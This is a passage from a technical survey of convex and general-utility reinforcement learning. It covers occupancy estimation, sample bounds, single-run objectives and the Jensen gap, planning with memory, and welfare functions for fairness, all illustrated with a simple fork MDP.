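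Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the correspondence is one-to-one only near each parameter setting, and that the occupancies near each setting include the first part of the line towards the optimum. They still call this a strong assumption, and note that it is difficult to relax beyond policies that store each probability separately. The published version, *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), adds a proof of global optimality for small state spaces. The proof uses gradient domination, an inequality like the lower bound above, in which the size of the gradient limits how far the policy can be from optimal.

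### Estimating occupancies in large spaces

Counting visits is enough when there are few states. In a large or continuous space, most states never appear in the sample, so the learner must generalise from the ones that do.

Kumar and colleagues argue that estimating an occupancy should be no harder than estimating the values $Q_r$, because an occupancy is only an average. This is reasonable for a single state, but the learner needs an estimate for every state-action pair it rewards. They propose an update modelled on temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating values. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the update shifts the estimate at $s$ towards

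$$\mu(s)+\gamma\,\hat d(s').$$

This reverses the conservation law for occupancies, in which the time spent in a state depends on the states that lead to it. On the left of the fork, $\mu(s)=0$ and the next state is always the left again, so the update drives the estimate to zero, although the true occupancy is $0.9p$. The mistake affects the proposed algorithm but not the gradient theorem. More generally, Barakat and colleagues note that the usual learning methods are hard to adapt to occupancies, because the equation for a state's value involves the states that follow it, while the equation for its occupancy involves the states that precede it.

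Their alternative is maximum likelihood estimation. They choose a family of probability distributions $p_\omega(s)$ over states with $m$ parameters, such as a softmax whose scores come from a neural network, or a mixture of Gaussians for continuous states. Given $n$ independent states drawn from the occupancy of the current policy, such as the last states of runs that end with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, the learner picks the parameters that maximise

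$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_\omega(s_i),$$

and multiplies the resulting state distribution by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to estimate the full occupancy.

If the family contains the true occupancy, Barakat and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{s,a}|\hat d(s,a)-d(s,a)|\ \le\ 6\sqrt{\frac{12\,m\log(2\lceil Bn\rceil/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The constant $B$ depends on the size of the parameters and on how strongly the probabilities respond to them. The bound depends on the number of parameters $m$ instead of the number of states, but it is still of little use for a large neural network. The left-hand side cannot exceed 2, and with a million parameters, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=1$, the bound falls below 2 only after about 2.7 billion samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a network may do much better in practice.

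An earlier method by Barakat and two co-authors (2023) fits the occupancy by least squares and weights the errors by the starting distribution. If a robot always starts in the same place, this fits the occupancy only there. The bound in the method's guarantee also grows with the inverse of the smallest starting probability, and this inverse is at least the number of states. Maximum likelihood avoids both problems because it weights states by how often the current policy visits them. But a small total error can still be large relative to the occupancy of a rare state, and the entropy reward is sensitive to this relative error.

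Lin and colleagues instead make assumptions about the transitions. In a bilinear MDP,

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s'),$$

where the learner knows the feature vectors $\phi$ and $\psi$ but not the matrix $M$. Let $\omega_h$ be the average of $\phi$ at step $h$ under the current policy. The occupancy at the next step is then

$$d_{h+1}(s,a)=\pi_{h+1}(a\mid s)\,\omega_h^\top M\,\psi(s).$$

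The learner therefore needs only an estimate of $M$ and one short vector per step. The on-policy algorithm estimates $\omega_h$ by averaging features over fresh runs of the current policy.

Lin and colleagues' off-policy algorithm reuses runs from earlier policies. Averaging the features of those runs would estimate the old policies' expected features, so they introduce backward feature regression. It starts at step $h$, where the learner can compute the current policy's expected features in any state directly. It then works back one step at a time, using regression to predict the next state's expected features from the present state and action. Old runs can be used for this regression because the transition probabilities don't depend on which policy chose the action. At the first step, the learner averages the predictions over the observed starting states to obtain $\omega_h$.

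The same regression works in the more general linear MDP, where $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top T(s')$ and each next state $s'$ has its own unknown vector $T(s')$. Lin and colleagues set the estimated vector to zero for every next state absent from the data, so memory use depends on the number of observed transitions rather than the number of states.

### Exploration and the number of samples

Even with accurate occupancy estimates, an algorithm can fail if its current policy never visits the best parts of the environment. Gradient methods often avoid this problem by assuming that the starting states cover the whole environment. Lin and colleagues instead add a bonus to the estimated value of actions whose features are rare in the data. In each round, their algorithm estimates the transitions, the occupancy and the recovered reward, then evaluates the policy with the bonus. It updates the policy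 by multiplying each action's probability by $\exp(\eta\hat Q(s,a))$ and rescaling, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat Q$ is the estimated value.

Concavity allows this to be analysed with ordinary RL tools. The utility never exceeds its tangent approximation, so the loss in utility is at most the loss in return under the recovered reward. The proof therefore has to bound the usual RL errors and the error in that reward.

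Lin and colleagues credit Marin Moreno, Eldowa and others with a method for small state spaces that also explores without a coverage assumption. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents the method, studies an online version of the problem in which the utility may change between runs. The method uses online mirror descent to change the occupancy gradually and adds a bonus for exploration. The learner doesn't know the occupancy polytope, so it re-estimates the polytope as data arrive.

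The same work considers a bandit version, where the learner observes the utility's value at its current occupancy but not the gradient, so it must infer a direction by trying different policies. In the fork, the entropy is 0.831 at $p=0.25$ and 0.875 at $p=0.30$, which gives an estimated slope of 0.87, compared with the true slope of 0.99 at $p=0.25$. With exact values, a smaller change in $p$ would give a more accurate estimate, but it would also magnify any noise in the values.

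The table compares the guarantees, omitting logarithms and most constants. Some works count samples in steps and others in whole runs. "Tabular" means that the learner can store a separate number for each state-action pair.

| Method | Setting | Main assumptions | Samples for error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy and colleagues, with a nearly optimal policy each round | Tabular | Oracle cost player | $1/\epsilon^3$ |
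| Zahavy and colleagues, with continual policy updates | Tabular | Oracle cost player | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Marin Moreno and colleagues (2025) | Tabular, fixed-length runs | Utility revealed after each run | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Marin Moreno and colleagues (2025), bandit version | Tabular, fixed-length runs | Only the utility's value revealed | Average regret tends to zero |
| Barakat and colleagues | Large state spaces | Accurate occupancy model with $m$ parameters; local one-to-one condition | $m/\epsilon^4$ |
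| Lin and colleagues, on-policy | Bilinear MDP | Known features; smooth utility | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| Lin and colleagues, off-policy | Bilinear or linear MDP | As above, plus a restricted policy class | $1/\epsilon^2$, up to a projection error |

Zahavy and colleagues' exponent of 3 comes from running about $1/\epsilon$ rounds, each of which takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to train a policy to accuracy $\epsilon$. Both bounds assume an oracle cost player, which supplies the reward without estimation error. They therefore exclude the samples needed to estimate occupancies, so comparing them directly with the bounds of Lin and colleagues would be misleading.

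Lin and colleagues' on-policy algorithm needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds and about $1/\epsilon^2$ fresh runs in each, because the reward must become more accurate as the target error shrinks. The off-policy algorithm adds only one run per round. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of runs by 16 on-policy and by 4 off-policy. The hidden constants can matter as much as the exponent. Doubling the length of each run multiplies the on-policy bound by 256 and the off-policy bound by 16. When the entropy smoothing dominates the constants, halving $\tau$ multiplies them by about 16 on-policy and 4 off-policy.

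The projection error arises because the off-policy algorithm restricts its policies to a simple class, such as softmax policies whose scores are linear in known features. If that class fits the required updates badly, more data won't remove the error. Both algorithms also assume that each entry of the recovered reward depends on only one or a few entries of the occupancy. Entropy and squared-distance imitation satisfy this, but a curved function of several returns generally doesn't, because each return depends on the whole occupancy.

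Barakat and colleagues' bound holds for the final policy, not for a mixture of policies like Lin and colleagues'. If the utility isn't concave, Barakat and colleagues prove only that about $m/\epsilon^2$ samples bring the expected squared gradient below $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen round of training, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their gradient method on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must avoid holes in the ice. For constrained, exploration and imitation objectives, the estimated gradient converged to almost the same direction as a reference gradient computed from many simulated runs. The policy trained to maximise entropy covered the lake better than a uniformly random policy. In another test, they penalised visits to costly squares. The agent trained without a penalty earned the highest reward but hit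 the most obstacles, while the agent trained with the largest penalty weight tested incurred the lowest cost and earned the lowest reward.

Barakat and colleagues tested whether estimating occupancies by maximum likelihood helps in larger state spaces. Their agents learned from demonstrations, with a utility that combined the return with a KL penalty for departing from the expert's occupancy. In the first environment, a 10-by-10 grid, each agent earned a reward only on reaching its own goal. The joint state space grows quickly as agents are added, and two agents have 10,000 combinations of positions. The experiments compared maximum likelihood with counting visits in problems with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 states, using five random seeds. Counting, with a batch of 100 for each occupancy estimate, did relatively well with 100 states, but maximum likelihood did much better in the larger problems.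 Maximum likelihood also remained effective when the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Barakat and colleagues then used two environments with continuous states. In a cooperative navigation task, counting required dividing the space into cells and performed worse. In a StarCraft II battle with three allied units against four enemies, counting was infeasible, so the experiment had no baseline. They describe these tests as a proof of concept and don't claim state-of-the-art performance. The comparison with counting supports their choice of estimator, but it doesn't show whether their method outperforms specialised imitation algorithms such as GAIL.

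Lin and colleagues also tested their algorithms on several concave objectives and environments. Their guarantees assume that the transitions are linear in known features, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. Other work has used large networks, including a language-model test of Liu and colleagues' robust general utility, but without a guarantee of global optimality. Lin and colleagues leave general function approximation to future work, which they say will require occupancy estimators and exploration bonuses suited to nonlinear representations.

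## Does the objective keep its meaning when a policy is run only a few times?

The utility $F(d)$ scores a policy's expected occupancy, an average over infinitely many runs, but a robot or a trading strategy may get only one run. The number of runs doesn't affect which policy is best in ordinary RL, but it can in a convex MDP, because a policy may divide its time evenly on average but unevenly in every run.

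### The Jensen gap

The realised occupancy of one run is

$$\hat d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\in\mathcal T(s,a)}\gamma^t,$$

where $\mathcal T(s,a)$ is the set of times at which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during that run. The realised occupancy varies from run to run, and its expectation is the occupancy measure $d$. The standard objective averages the occupancies and then applies $F$. If only one run counts, it makes more sense to apply $F$ to each run and then average the scores. Jensen's inequality relates the two for any concave $F$:

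$$\mathbb E\big[F(\hat d)\big]\ \le\ F\big(\mathbb E[\hat d]\big)=F(d).$$

The two sides are equal if $F$ is linear. If $F$ is strictly concave, they differ unless every run has the same occupancy.

In the fork at $p=1/2$, the expected occupancy is 0.45 on each side and its entropy is 0.95. But each run spends 0.9 of its time on one side and none on the other, so every run has entropy 0.33, whatever the value of $p$. A designer who wants even coverage within a single run therefore has no reason to prefer $p=1/2$ to "always left".

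Policies with the same expected occupancy can also differ in their single-run utility. In the MDP with one state and two actions, suppose the goal is to maximise the entropy of the actions. An even mixture of "always the first" and "always the second" scores 0 in every run. The stationary policy that tosses a coin at each step has the same expected occupancy but averages about 0.67 with a discount factor of 0.9, close to the maximum of 0.69. The guarantee for the game-based algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues covers a mixture, so if the agent will run only once, the stationary policy computed from the average occupancy may be a much better choice.

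### From one run to many

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, define an objective for any number of runs $n$:

$$F_n(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[F(\hat d_n)\big],\qquad \hat d_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat d^{(i)},$$

where $\hat d^{(i)}$ is the realised occupancy of run $i$. As $n$ grows, $F_n(\pi)$ approaches the standard utility. In the fork at $p=1/2$, the expected entropy is 0.33 for one run, 0.64 for two, 0.90 for ten and 0.944 for a hundred, compared with a limit of 0.949.

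They also bound the loss from optimising the standard objective when only $n$ runs count. Let $\pi^*$ maximise $F(d)$ and $\pi_n$ maximise $F_n$. Suppose that there are $S$ states, that each run lasts $T$ steps, and that $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the sum of the absolute changes in occupancy. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$F_n(\pi_n)-F_n(\pi^*)\ \le\ 4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}}.$$

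The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but it is very loose. With $L=1$, three states, six steps and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 146 for a single run, although the utilities of two occupancies cannot differ by more than 2. It falls below 2 only after about 5,300 runs. The bound also shouldn't be stated with a probability, because its left-hand side is a fixed number.

A simpler argument works when the utility is concave. By Jensen's inequality, $F_n(\pi_n)$ is at most the standard utility of $\pi_n$, which is at most that of $\pi^*$. The loss is therefore at most the Jensen gap of $\pi^*$, which is at most $L\sqrt{S/n}$ for independent runs.

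How fast the gap shrinks depends on the shape of $F$. In the fork at $p=1/2$, the entropy gap is roughly $0.45/n$ for large $n$. If the utility is instead the smaller of the two side occupancies, which has a kink at the even split, the gap is roughly $0.36/\sqrt n$. After a hundred runs, the two gaps are about 0.0045 and 0.036.

A lower bound comes from Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*. If $F$ is strongly concave with curvature at least $c$, then for any stationary policy

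$$F(d)-F_n(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{c}{2n}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d(s,a)\big].$$

The variances measure how much the runs differ. For the fork with the utility $-\sum_s d(s)^2$, the state version of this bound is exact, and at $p=1/2$ the gap is $0.405/n$.

### Why memory helps

In a single run of the fork, no policy can do better, because the agent makes only one decision. If the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, it can use its memory to balance its visits. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts at a hub between two rooms. It has just enough time for two trips, each exploring one room and returning to the hub.

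In two trips, a stationary policy that goes left with probability $p$ visits both rooms with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most $1/2$. At $p=1/2$, it visits the left room twice in a quarter of runs and the right room twice in another quarter. An agent that remembers its first trip can always visit both rooms by choosing the other one for the second trip. This policy and the stationary one with $p=1/2$ both make one trip to each room on average, so the standard objective doesn't distinguish between them.

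If every trip takes the same time, the agent could use a clock instead of a memory here, following the rule "left first, right second". But suppose the first room is random, with both rooms equally likely. A policy that knows only the time and the current state then visits both rooms in half of the runs, while one that remembers the first room always does. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that in some discounted problems, the best time-dependent policy beats every stationary one, and the best history-dependent policy beats every time-dependent one.

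For a single run, Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal. They also claim that the best policy without memory generally has to randomise. This is true of stationary policies, as the hub shows, but their definition also allows policies that change over time. Such policies use each decision rule for a given state and time at most once per run. The expected utility is therefore linear in each rule separately, so some deterministic time-dependent policy is optimal among them, although a policy with memory can still do better.

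Memory can also carry over from one run to the next. In *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) distinguish runs that take place one after another, parallel runs with communication, and parallel runs without it. The first two cases are equivalent to a single run of a larger MDP. In two runs of the fork, for example, the agent can go left once and right once, which gives the full entropy of 0.95. In the third case, the best policy may have to randomise. Two copies of a deterministic policy take the same side of the fork and score 0.33, whereas two copies of the policy with $p=1/2$ average 0.64.

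### Experiments on single runs

Mutti and colleagues compared policies optimised for a single run with policies optimised for the expected occupancy. They used three small MDPs and 1,000 runs per setting.

- Exploration: the agent had six steps to cover three states evenly. The single-run policy visited each state twice in every run, which gives the maximum entropy of $\log 3\approx1.10$. The other policy randomised in all three states and fell short in some runs.
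- Imitation: the agent had 12 steps to match an expert who spends one third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy matched these proportions exactly in every run, and the other policy sometimes missed them.
- Risk: over five steps, the agent chose between a safe state with a reward of 1 and a risky state with a reward of 10, from which it could fall into a state with no reward. The score was the conditional value at risk at level 0.4, the average over the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-run policy, which could react to earlier luck, did significantly better.

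These results show that the loss can be substantial, but they do not isolate the effect of having only one run. Mutti and colleagues computed the comparison policies from the constraints for long-run average occupancy, but the test runs lasted only 5 to 12 steps, so some of the loss may come from the short runs. The risk task also fits the definition poorly, because the return of one realised run is a single number and has no worst 40%.

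### The cost of finding the best policy

One can find the best policy for a single run by treating the entire history as the state. The agent's only reward is $F(\hat d)$, received at the end of the run. This turns the task into ordinary RL, and Mutti and colleagues solve their small examples this way. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With 10 states and 20 steps, there can be $10^{20}$ sequences of states, before counting actions.

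A cleverer representation can't remove this difficulty in general. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses decision problems in which the agent can't fully observe the state. Santos and colleagues give a shorter proof for discounted problems, based on the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some subset of a given list of whole numbers adds up to a target $k$.

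In their construction, the agent passes through one state for each number and decides whether to include it. The utility is minus the squared difference between the chosen total and $k$, with weights that cancel the discounting. A policy can score 0 in a single run only if some subset adds up to $k$. For example, no subset of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 7, so every run scores below 0. The standard objective is still easy to satisfy, because including each number with probability 7/17 makes the expected total exactly 7.

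Learning the environment is less of an obstacle than planning in it. Mutti and colleagues show that if the utility is known and an oracle solves every planning problem exactly, a learner's total loss over $K$ runs is at most of order $T^2S\sqrt{AK}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The average loss per run therefore tends to zero as $K$ grows.

### Longer runs

The gap does not generally disappear when a single run lasts forever. Mutti and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it would, but Santos and colleagues showed otherwise in 2024. Their counterexample is the fork, where a run that goes left stays there however long it lasts.

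With discounting, the gap can persist even if the agent can move freely between states, because the early steps have most of the weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps after the first hundred have a total weight of about 0.00003, so extending the run beyond that point can hardly correct an imbalance.

For long-run averages, the gap depends on the transitions. If the process can keep returning to only one group of states under every stationary policy, the share of time a policy spends in each state converges to the same value in every run, and the gap disappears for any bounded, continuous utility. Santos and colleagues tested this in three small MDPs by adding noise that let the agent move from any state to any other. The gap vanished in all three as the discount factor approached 1, but remained at lower discount factors.

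The result applies to infinitely long runs, so a real run must be long enough for the averages to settle. If an agent in a noisy fork has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing sides at each step, about nine in ten runs of 100 steps will stay on one side.

### Planning during the run

An agent can plan from the history that has actually occurred instead of computing the best action for every possible history in advance. Santos and colleagues (2025) add a running occupancy to the state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, the agent adds $\gamma^t$ to the entry for $(s,a)$. At the end of the run, it rescales the entries to sum to one and applies the utility to the result. With a discount factor of 0.9, different histories always lead to different combinations of state and running occupancy, so there are as many combinations as histories. The running occupancy is still easier to update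 than a full record of the history.

At each step, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and focuses on those that look promising. The agent then takes the best action found, observes the next state and searches again. As the number of simulations grows, the chosen actions become optimal for a run cut off after $H$ steps. The cut-off adds an error of at most $8L\gamma^H$, which is about $0.0002L$ for $H=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

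Santos and colleagues compared tree search with random actions and with the best policy for the expected occupancy, using 4,000 search iterations per step and 10 runs per setting. The table gives the average cost of a single run (lower is better). Frozen Lake, Taxi and Mountain Car are standard test environments. In the worst-case task, the standard objective is the largest of three expected costs, while the cost of a single run is the largest of the three realised costs.

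| Task | Environment | Random | Best for expected occupancy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Small MDP | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | Frozen Lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration | Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration | Mountain Car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation | Small MDP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation | Frozen Lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation | Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
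| Imitation | Mountain Car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst case of three costs | Small MDP | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search had the lowest cost in every setting except imitation in Taxi, where it tied with the policy for the expected occupancy. In the exploration tasks on the three standard environments, the policy for the expected occupancy was only slightly better than acting at random. The experiment doesn't include a simpler policy with limited memory, such as one that remembers the last few states, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a full search. Tree search also needs a simulator of the environment, and the running occupancy has one entry for every state-action pair, which becomes impractical in large problems.

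### When the standard formulation is appropriate

The standard formulation is exact for linear utilities. It is also a good approximation when the result depends on the combined occupancy of many independent runs, as with the electricity company's water heaters, where only total consumption matters. Similarly, a researcher who collects data over many runs may need the whole dataset, but not each run, to cover the environment.

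Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained RL among the problems for which the number of runs makes no difference, but this assumes that the constraint applies to the expected occupancy. If time spent on the left of the fork is limited to 0.6, the policy $p=2/3$ meets the limit on average but breaks it in two thirds of runs. If the limit must hold in every run, the agent can only go right.

Even when only one run counts, the standard problem is useful because its optimum is an upper bound on the single-run utility of any policy, including those with memory. If a policy's single-run utility is close to this bound, searching over history-dependent policies can improve it only slightly. A large gap doesn't prove that a better policy exists. In the fork, the bound for entropy is 0.95, but the best single-run value is 0.33. The choice between the two objectives can also depend on values. If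 each side of the fork benefits a different person, $p=1/2$ is fair in expectation, but every run favours one of them.

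## How can fairness be written as an objective over occupancy?

When a policy affects several people or groups, each has a return of its own. If $r_i(s,a)$ is the benefit to person or group $i$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J_i(d)=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

is linear in the occupancy measure, so every concave welfare function $W$ gives a convex MDP with the utility $F(d)=W(J_1(d),\dots,J_n(d))$. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, use this to compute fair policies in polynomial time when the transitions and rewards are known.

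Suppose that in the fork, group A earns 1 per step on the left and group B earns 4 per step on the right. Their returns are

$$J_A=0.9p,\qquad J_B=3.6(1-p).$$

A weighted sum of these returns, like any fixed reward in the fork, can't make a compromise the only optimum, and changing the weights only switches the agent from one side to the other. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a logistics company trains an agent to maximise completed deliveries, and service to some locations gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for those locations, the agent starts to neglect others.

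### Welfare functions and the values behind them

Several common welfare functions belong to one family, α-fairness, which Ju and colleagues take from research on communication networks:

$$W_\alpha(J)=\sum_i\frac{J_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\ge0,\ \alpha\neq1),\qquad W_1(J)=\sum_i\log J_i.$$

A small gain to person $i$ raises $W_\alpha$ at the rate $J_i^{-\alpha}$. If one person has half the return of another, a small gain to the person with the lower return counts $2^\alpha$ times as much. In the fork, for any $\alpha>0$, the best policy makes B's return $4^{1/\alpha}$ times A's.

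| Welfare function | Formula | Best $p$ | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum ($\alpha=0$) | $\sum_i J_i$ | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | $2\sum_i\sqrt{J_i}$ | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2.88 |
| Nash welfare ($\alpha=1$) | $\sum_i\log J_i$ | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| $\alpha=2$ | $-\sum_i 1/J_i$ | 0.67 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Max-min ($\alpha\to\infty$) | $\min_i J_i$ | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

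The utilitarian sum counts a unit of benefit equally whoever receives it. Maximizing it leaves A with nothing because each step on the right produces four times as much benefit. Max-min depends only on the return of the worst-off. Raising A's return from 0 to 0.72 lowers B's by 2.88, and the max-min objective would still increase if A gained less and B lost more, as long as B did not become the worst-off.

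Nash welfare is the product of the returns. The product itself is not concave, but its logarithm is, and both have the same maximum. Nash welfare weighs percentage changes equally. Moving from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.6$ raises A's return by 20% and lowers B's by 20%, so a small step in either direction brings no first-order gain. More generally, if $d^*$ maximises Nash welfare, then for every other occupancy $d$

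$$\sum_i\frac{J_i(d)-J_i(d^*)}{J_i(d^*)}\le0.$$

This condition is called proportional fairness. It is equivalent to the condition that no policy earns more than $d^*$ under the recovered reward $\sum_i r_i(s,a)/J_i(d^*)$. In the fork, that reward is $1/0.45\approx2.22$ on the left and $4/1.8\approx2.22$ on the right. The utility $\log d(\text{left})+\log d(\text{right})$ gives the same values because it differs from Nash welfare here only by the constant $\log4$.

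The inequality also implies that the ratios $J_i(d)/J_i(d^*)$ add up to at most $n$. If returns can't be negative, each person therefore gets at least $1/n$ of the highest return any policy could give them. In the fork, each group gets exactly half of its maximum. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) proves a version of this guarantee that compares the Nash policy with the max-min policy.

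*FairDICE* (2025) relates Nash welfare to the Eisenberg-Gale programme, a classical method for computing fair and efficient market equilibria. In an MDP with a single state, maximising the sum of logarithms resembles this programme. The convex MDP extends the programme to a sequence of decisions.

The generalised Gini welfare function weights people by rank instead. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)}\le\dots\le J_{(n)}$, and computes

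$$W(J)=\sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,J_{(k)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge0,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

The worst-off person gets the largest weight. Equal weights give the average return, and $w_1=1$ gives max-min. The function is concave because it is the minimum of the weighted sums over all ways of assigning the weights to people. It is also piecewise linear, so the best policy can jump when the weights change slightly. In the fork, the best policy is $p=0$ if $w_1<0.8$ and $p=0.8$ if $w_1>0.8$.

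Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that an optimum of such a piecewise-linear function also maximises some weighted sum of the returns. In the fork, the policy $p=0.8$ maximises the sum with weights 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, but so does every other $p$. They also argue that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, as in the fork, where each deterministic policy leaves one group with nothing.

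### Axioms for choosing a welfare function

Most proposals start from three requirements. Monotonicity means that welfare never falls when someone gains and nobody loses. Symmetry means that swapping two people's returns does not change welfare. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires that welfare rise when a better-off person gives part of their advantage to a worse-off one. The utilitarian sum fails the last requirement because such a transfer leaves the sum unchanged.

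Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) require concavity instead in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*. Concavity and symmetry together guarantee that such a transfer never lowers welfare. For example, suppose a transfer changes the returns from (1, 4) to (2, 3). The new returns are a weighted average of (1, 4) and its mirror image (4, 1), with weights 2/3 and 1/3. These two have the same welfare by symmetry, so their average has at least that much by concavity. Tu and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that if all participants are interchangeable, some policy that treats them symmetrically is optimal under every welfare function they consider.

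They also require welfare to equal $c$ when everyone's return is $c$. This matters because their objective adds the welfare of participants, such as taxi drivers, to the return of the platform that coordinates them. The geometric mean of the returns meets this condition but the sum of their logarithms doesn't, although both rank policies the same way when welfare is the whole objective.

Mandal and Gan propose four axioms for sequential problems:

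- Pareto optimality: if one policy gives somebody more than another and nobody less, it must score higher.
- Anonymity: the names of the people don't matter.
- Continuity: if one policy ranks between two others, some average of the occupancies of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each person's returns under them.

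The continuity axiom is defined using averages of occupancies because averaging action probabilities may not produce intermediate returns. Max-min violates Pareto optimality because it ranks (1, 4) and (1, 5) equally. It also violates neutrality, because rescaling one party's returns can reverse its preference. For example, it prefers (2, 2) to (1, 4), but dividing B's returns by four changes these to (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), and it then prefers the second, even though the ratio between the two options is unchanged for each party. The generalised Gini function also violates neutrality.

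Mandal and Gan prove that, with at least four actions in every state, Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms, apart from transformations that leave the ranking unchanged. The result holds strictly only for positive returns, because the product is zero for both (0, 1) and (0, 2). Its persuasiveness also depends on the neutrality axiom, which already assumes that only ratios matter. In the survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) find that definitions of fairness in RL are highly inconsistent and that researchers often choose one without much justification. They call for more work on how to choose a measure for a given problem.

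### Are the returns comparable?

A welfare function compares one group's return with another's, but designers choose the rewards behind those returns, and one unit may not mean the same to A as to B. Suppose we measure B's benefit in units four times as large, so that B earns 1 per step on the right instead of 4. Every $p$ now gives the same utilitarian sum, and the max-min policy moves from $p=0.8$ to $p=0.5$, although nothing has changed for either group.

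Nash welfare avoids this problem. Multiplying one person's returns by a constant multiplies the product by the same constant under every policy, so the best policy in the fork is still $p=0.5$. Fan and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because designers don't have to tune the relative sizes of the rewards. However, adding a constant to one person's returns can change the best policy. If A also receives 0.45 under every policy, the optimum moves to $p=0.25$. The designer must therefore decide whether to count what people would have under any policy.

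Another reply is to divide each person's return by the highest return that person could get. Max-min then chooses $p=0.5$ in the fork, whichever units we use. But this treats half of a small maximum as equal to half of a large one, which can be unfair to someone for whom even the best policy does little. Returns are easier to compare when they measure a concrete quantity, such as drivers' earnings or waiting times. A designer can aim to equalise waiting times without claiming that everyone finds waiting equally unpleasant.

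### Fairness as a constraint

A designer can also maximise the total return subject to a limit on inequality. The condition $|J_A-J_B|\le\epsilon$ is two linear inequalities, so the feasible set stays convex. In the fork, setting $\epsilon=0.9$ makes $p=0.6$ the best policy, with returns of 0.54 and 1.44. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the max-min policy, $p=0.8$.

The two approaches can disagree even when the groups' interests don't conflict. Suppose one policy gives both A and B their maximum returns, 0.9 and 3.6. A gap limit of zero would force the agent to give up 2.7 of B's return without helping A. This sacrifice would never increase a monotone welfare function.

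Some inequality limits are convex but not linear. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) uses Jain's fairness index to share work among agents. Applied to returns, the index is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i J_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i J_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 if everyone has the same return and $1/n$ if one person has everything. The index is not a concave function, but requiring it to be at least $\tau$ is the same as requiring

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i J_i^2}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\tau}}\sum_i J_i,$$

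which is a convex constraint. For two groups, a minimum of 0.9 means that neither may have more than twice the return of the other. The highest total in the fork is then at $p=2/3$, with returns of 0.6 and 1.2.

Group fairness often concerns decisions instead of returns. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, study settings such as lending, in which a decision now can affect whether a person qualifies later. An applicant's state consists of an observed feature $x$, such as a credit score, and a hidden qualification $y$, which is 1 if the applicant would repay. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate at every step. If $d_h^A(x,y,a)$ is group A's occupancy at step $h$ and $a=1$ means approval, the constraint with a tolerance $c$ is

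$$\Big|\sum_{x,y}d_h^A(x,y,1)-\sum_{x,y}d_h^B(x,y,1)\Big|\le c.$$

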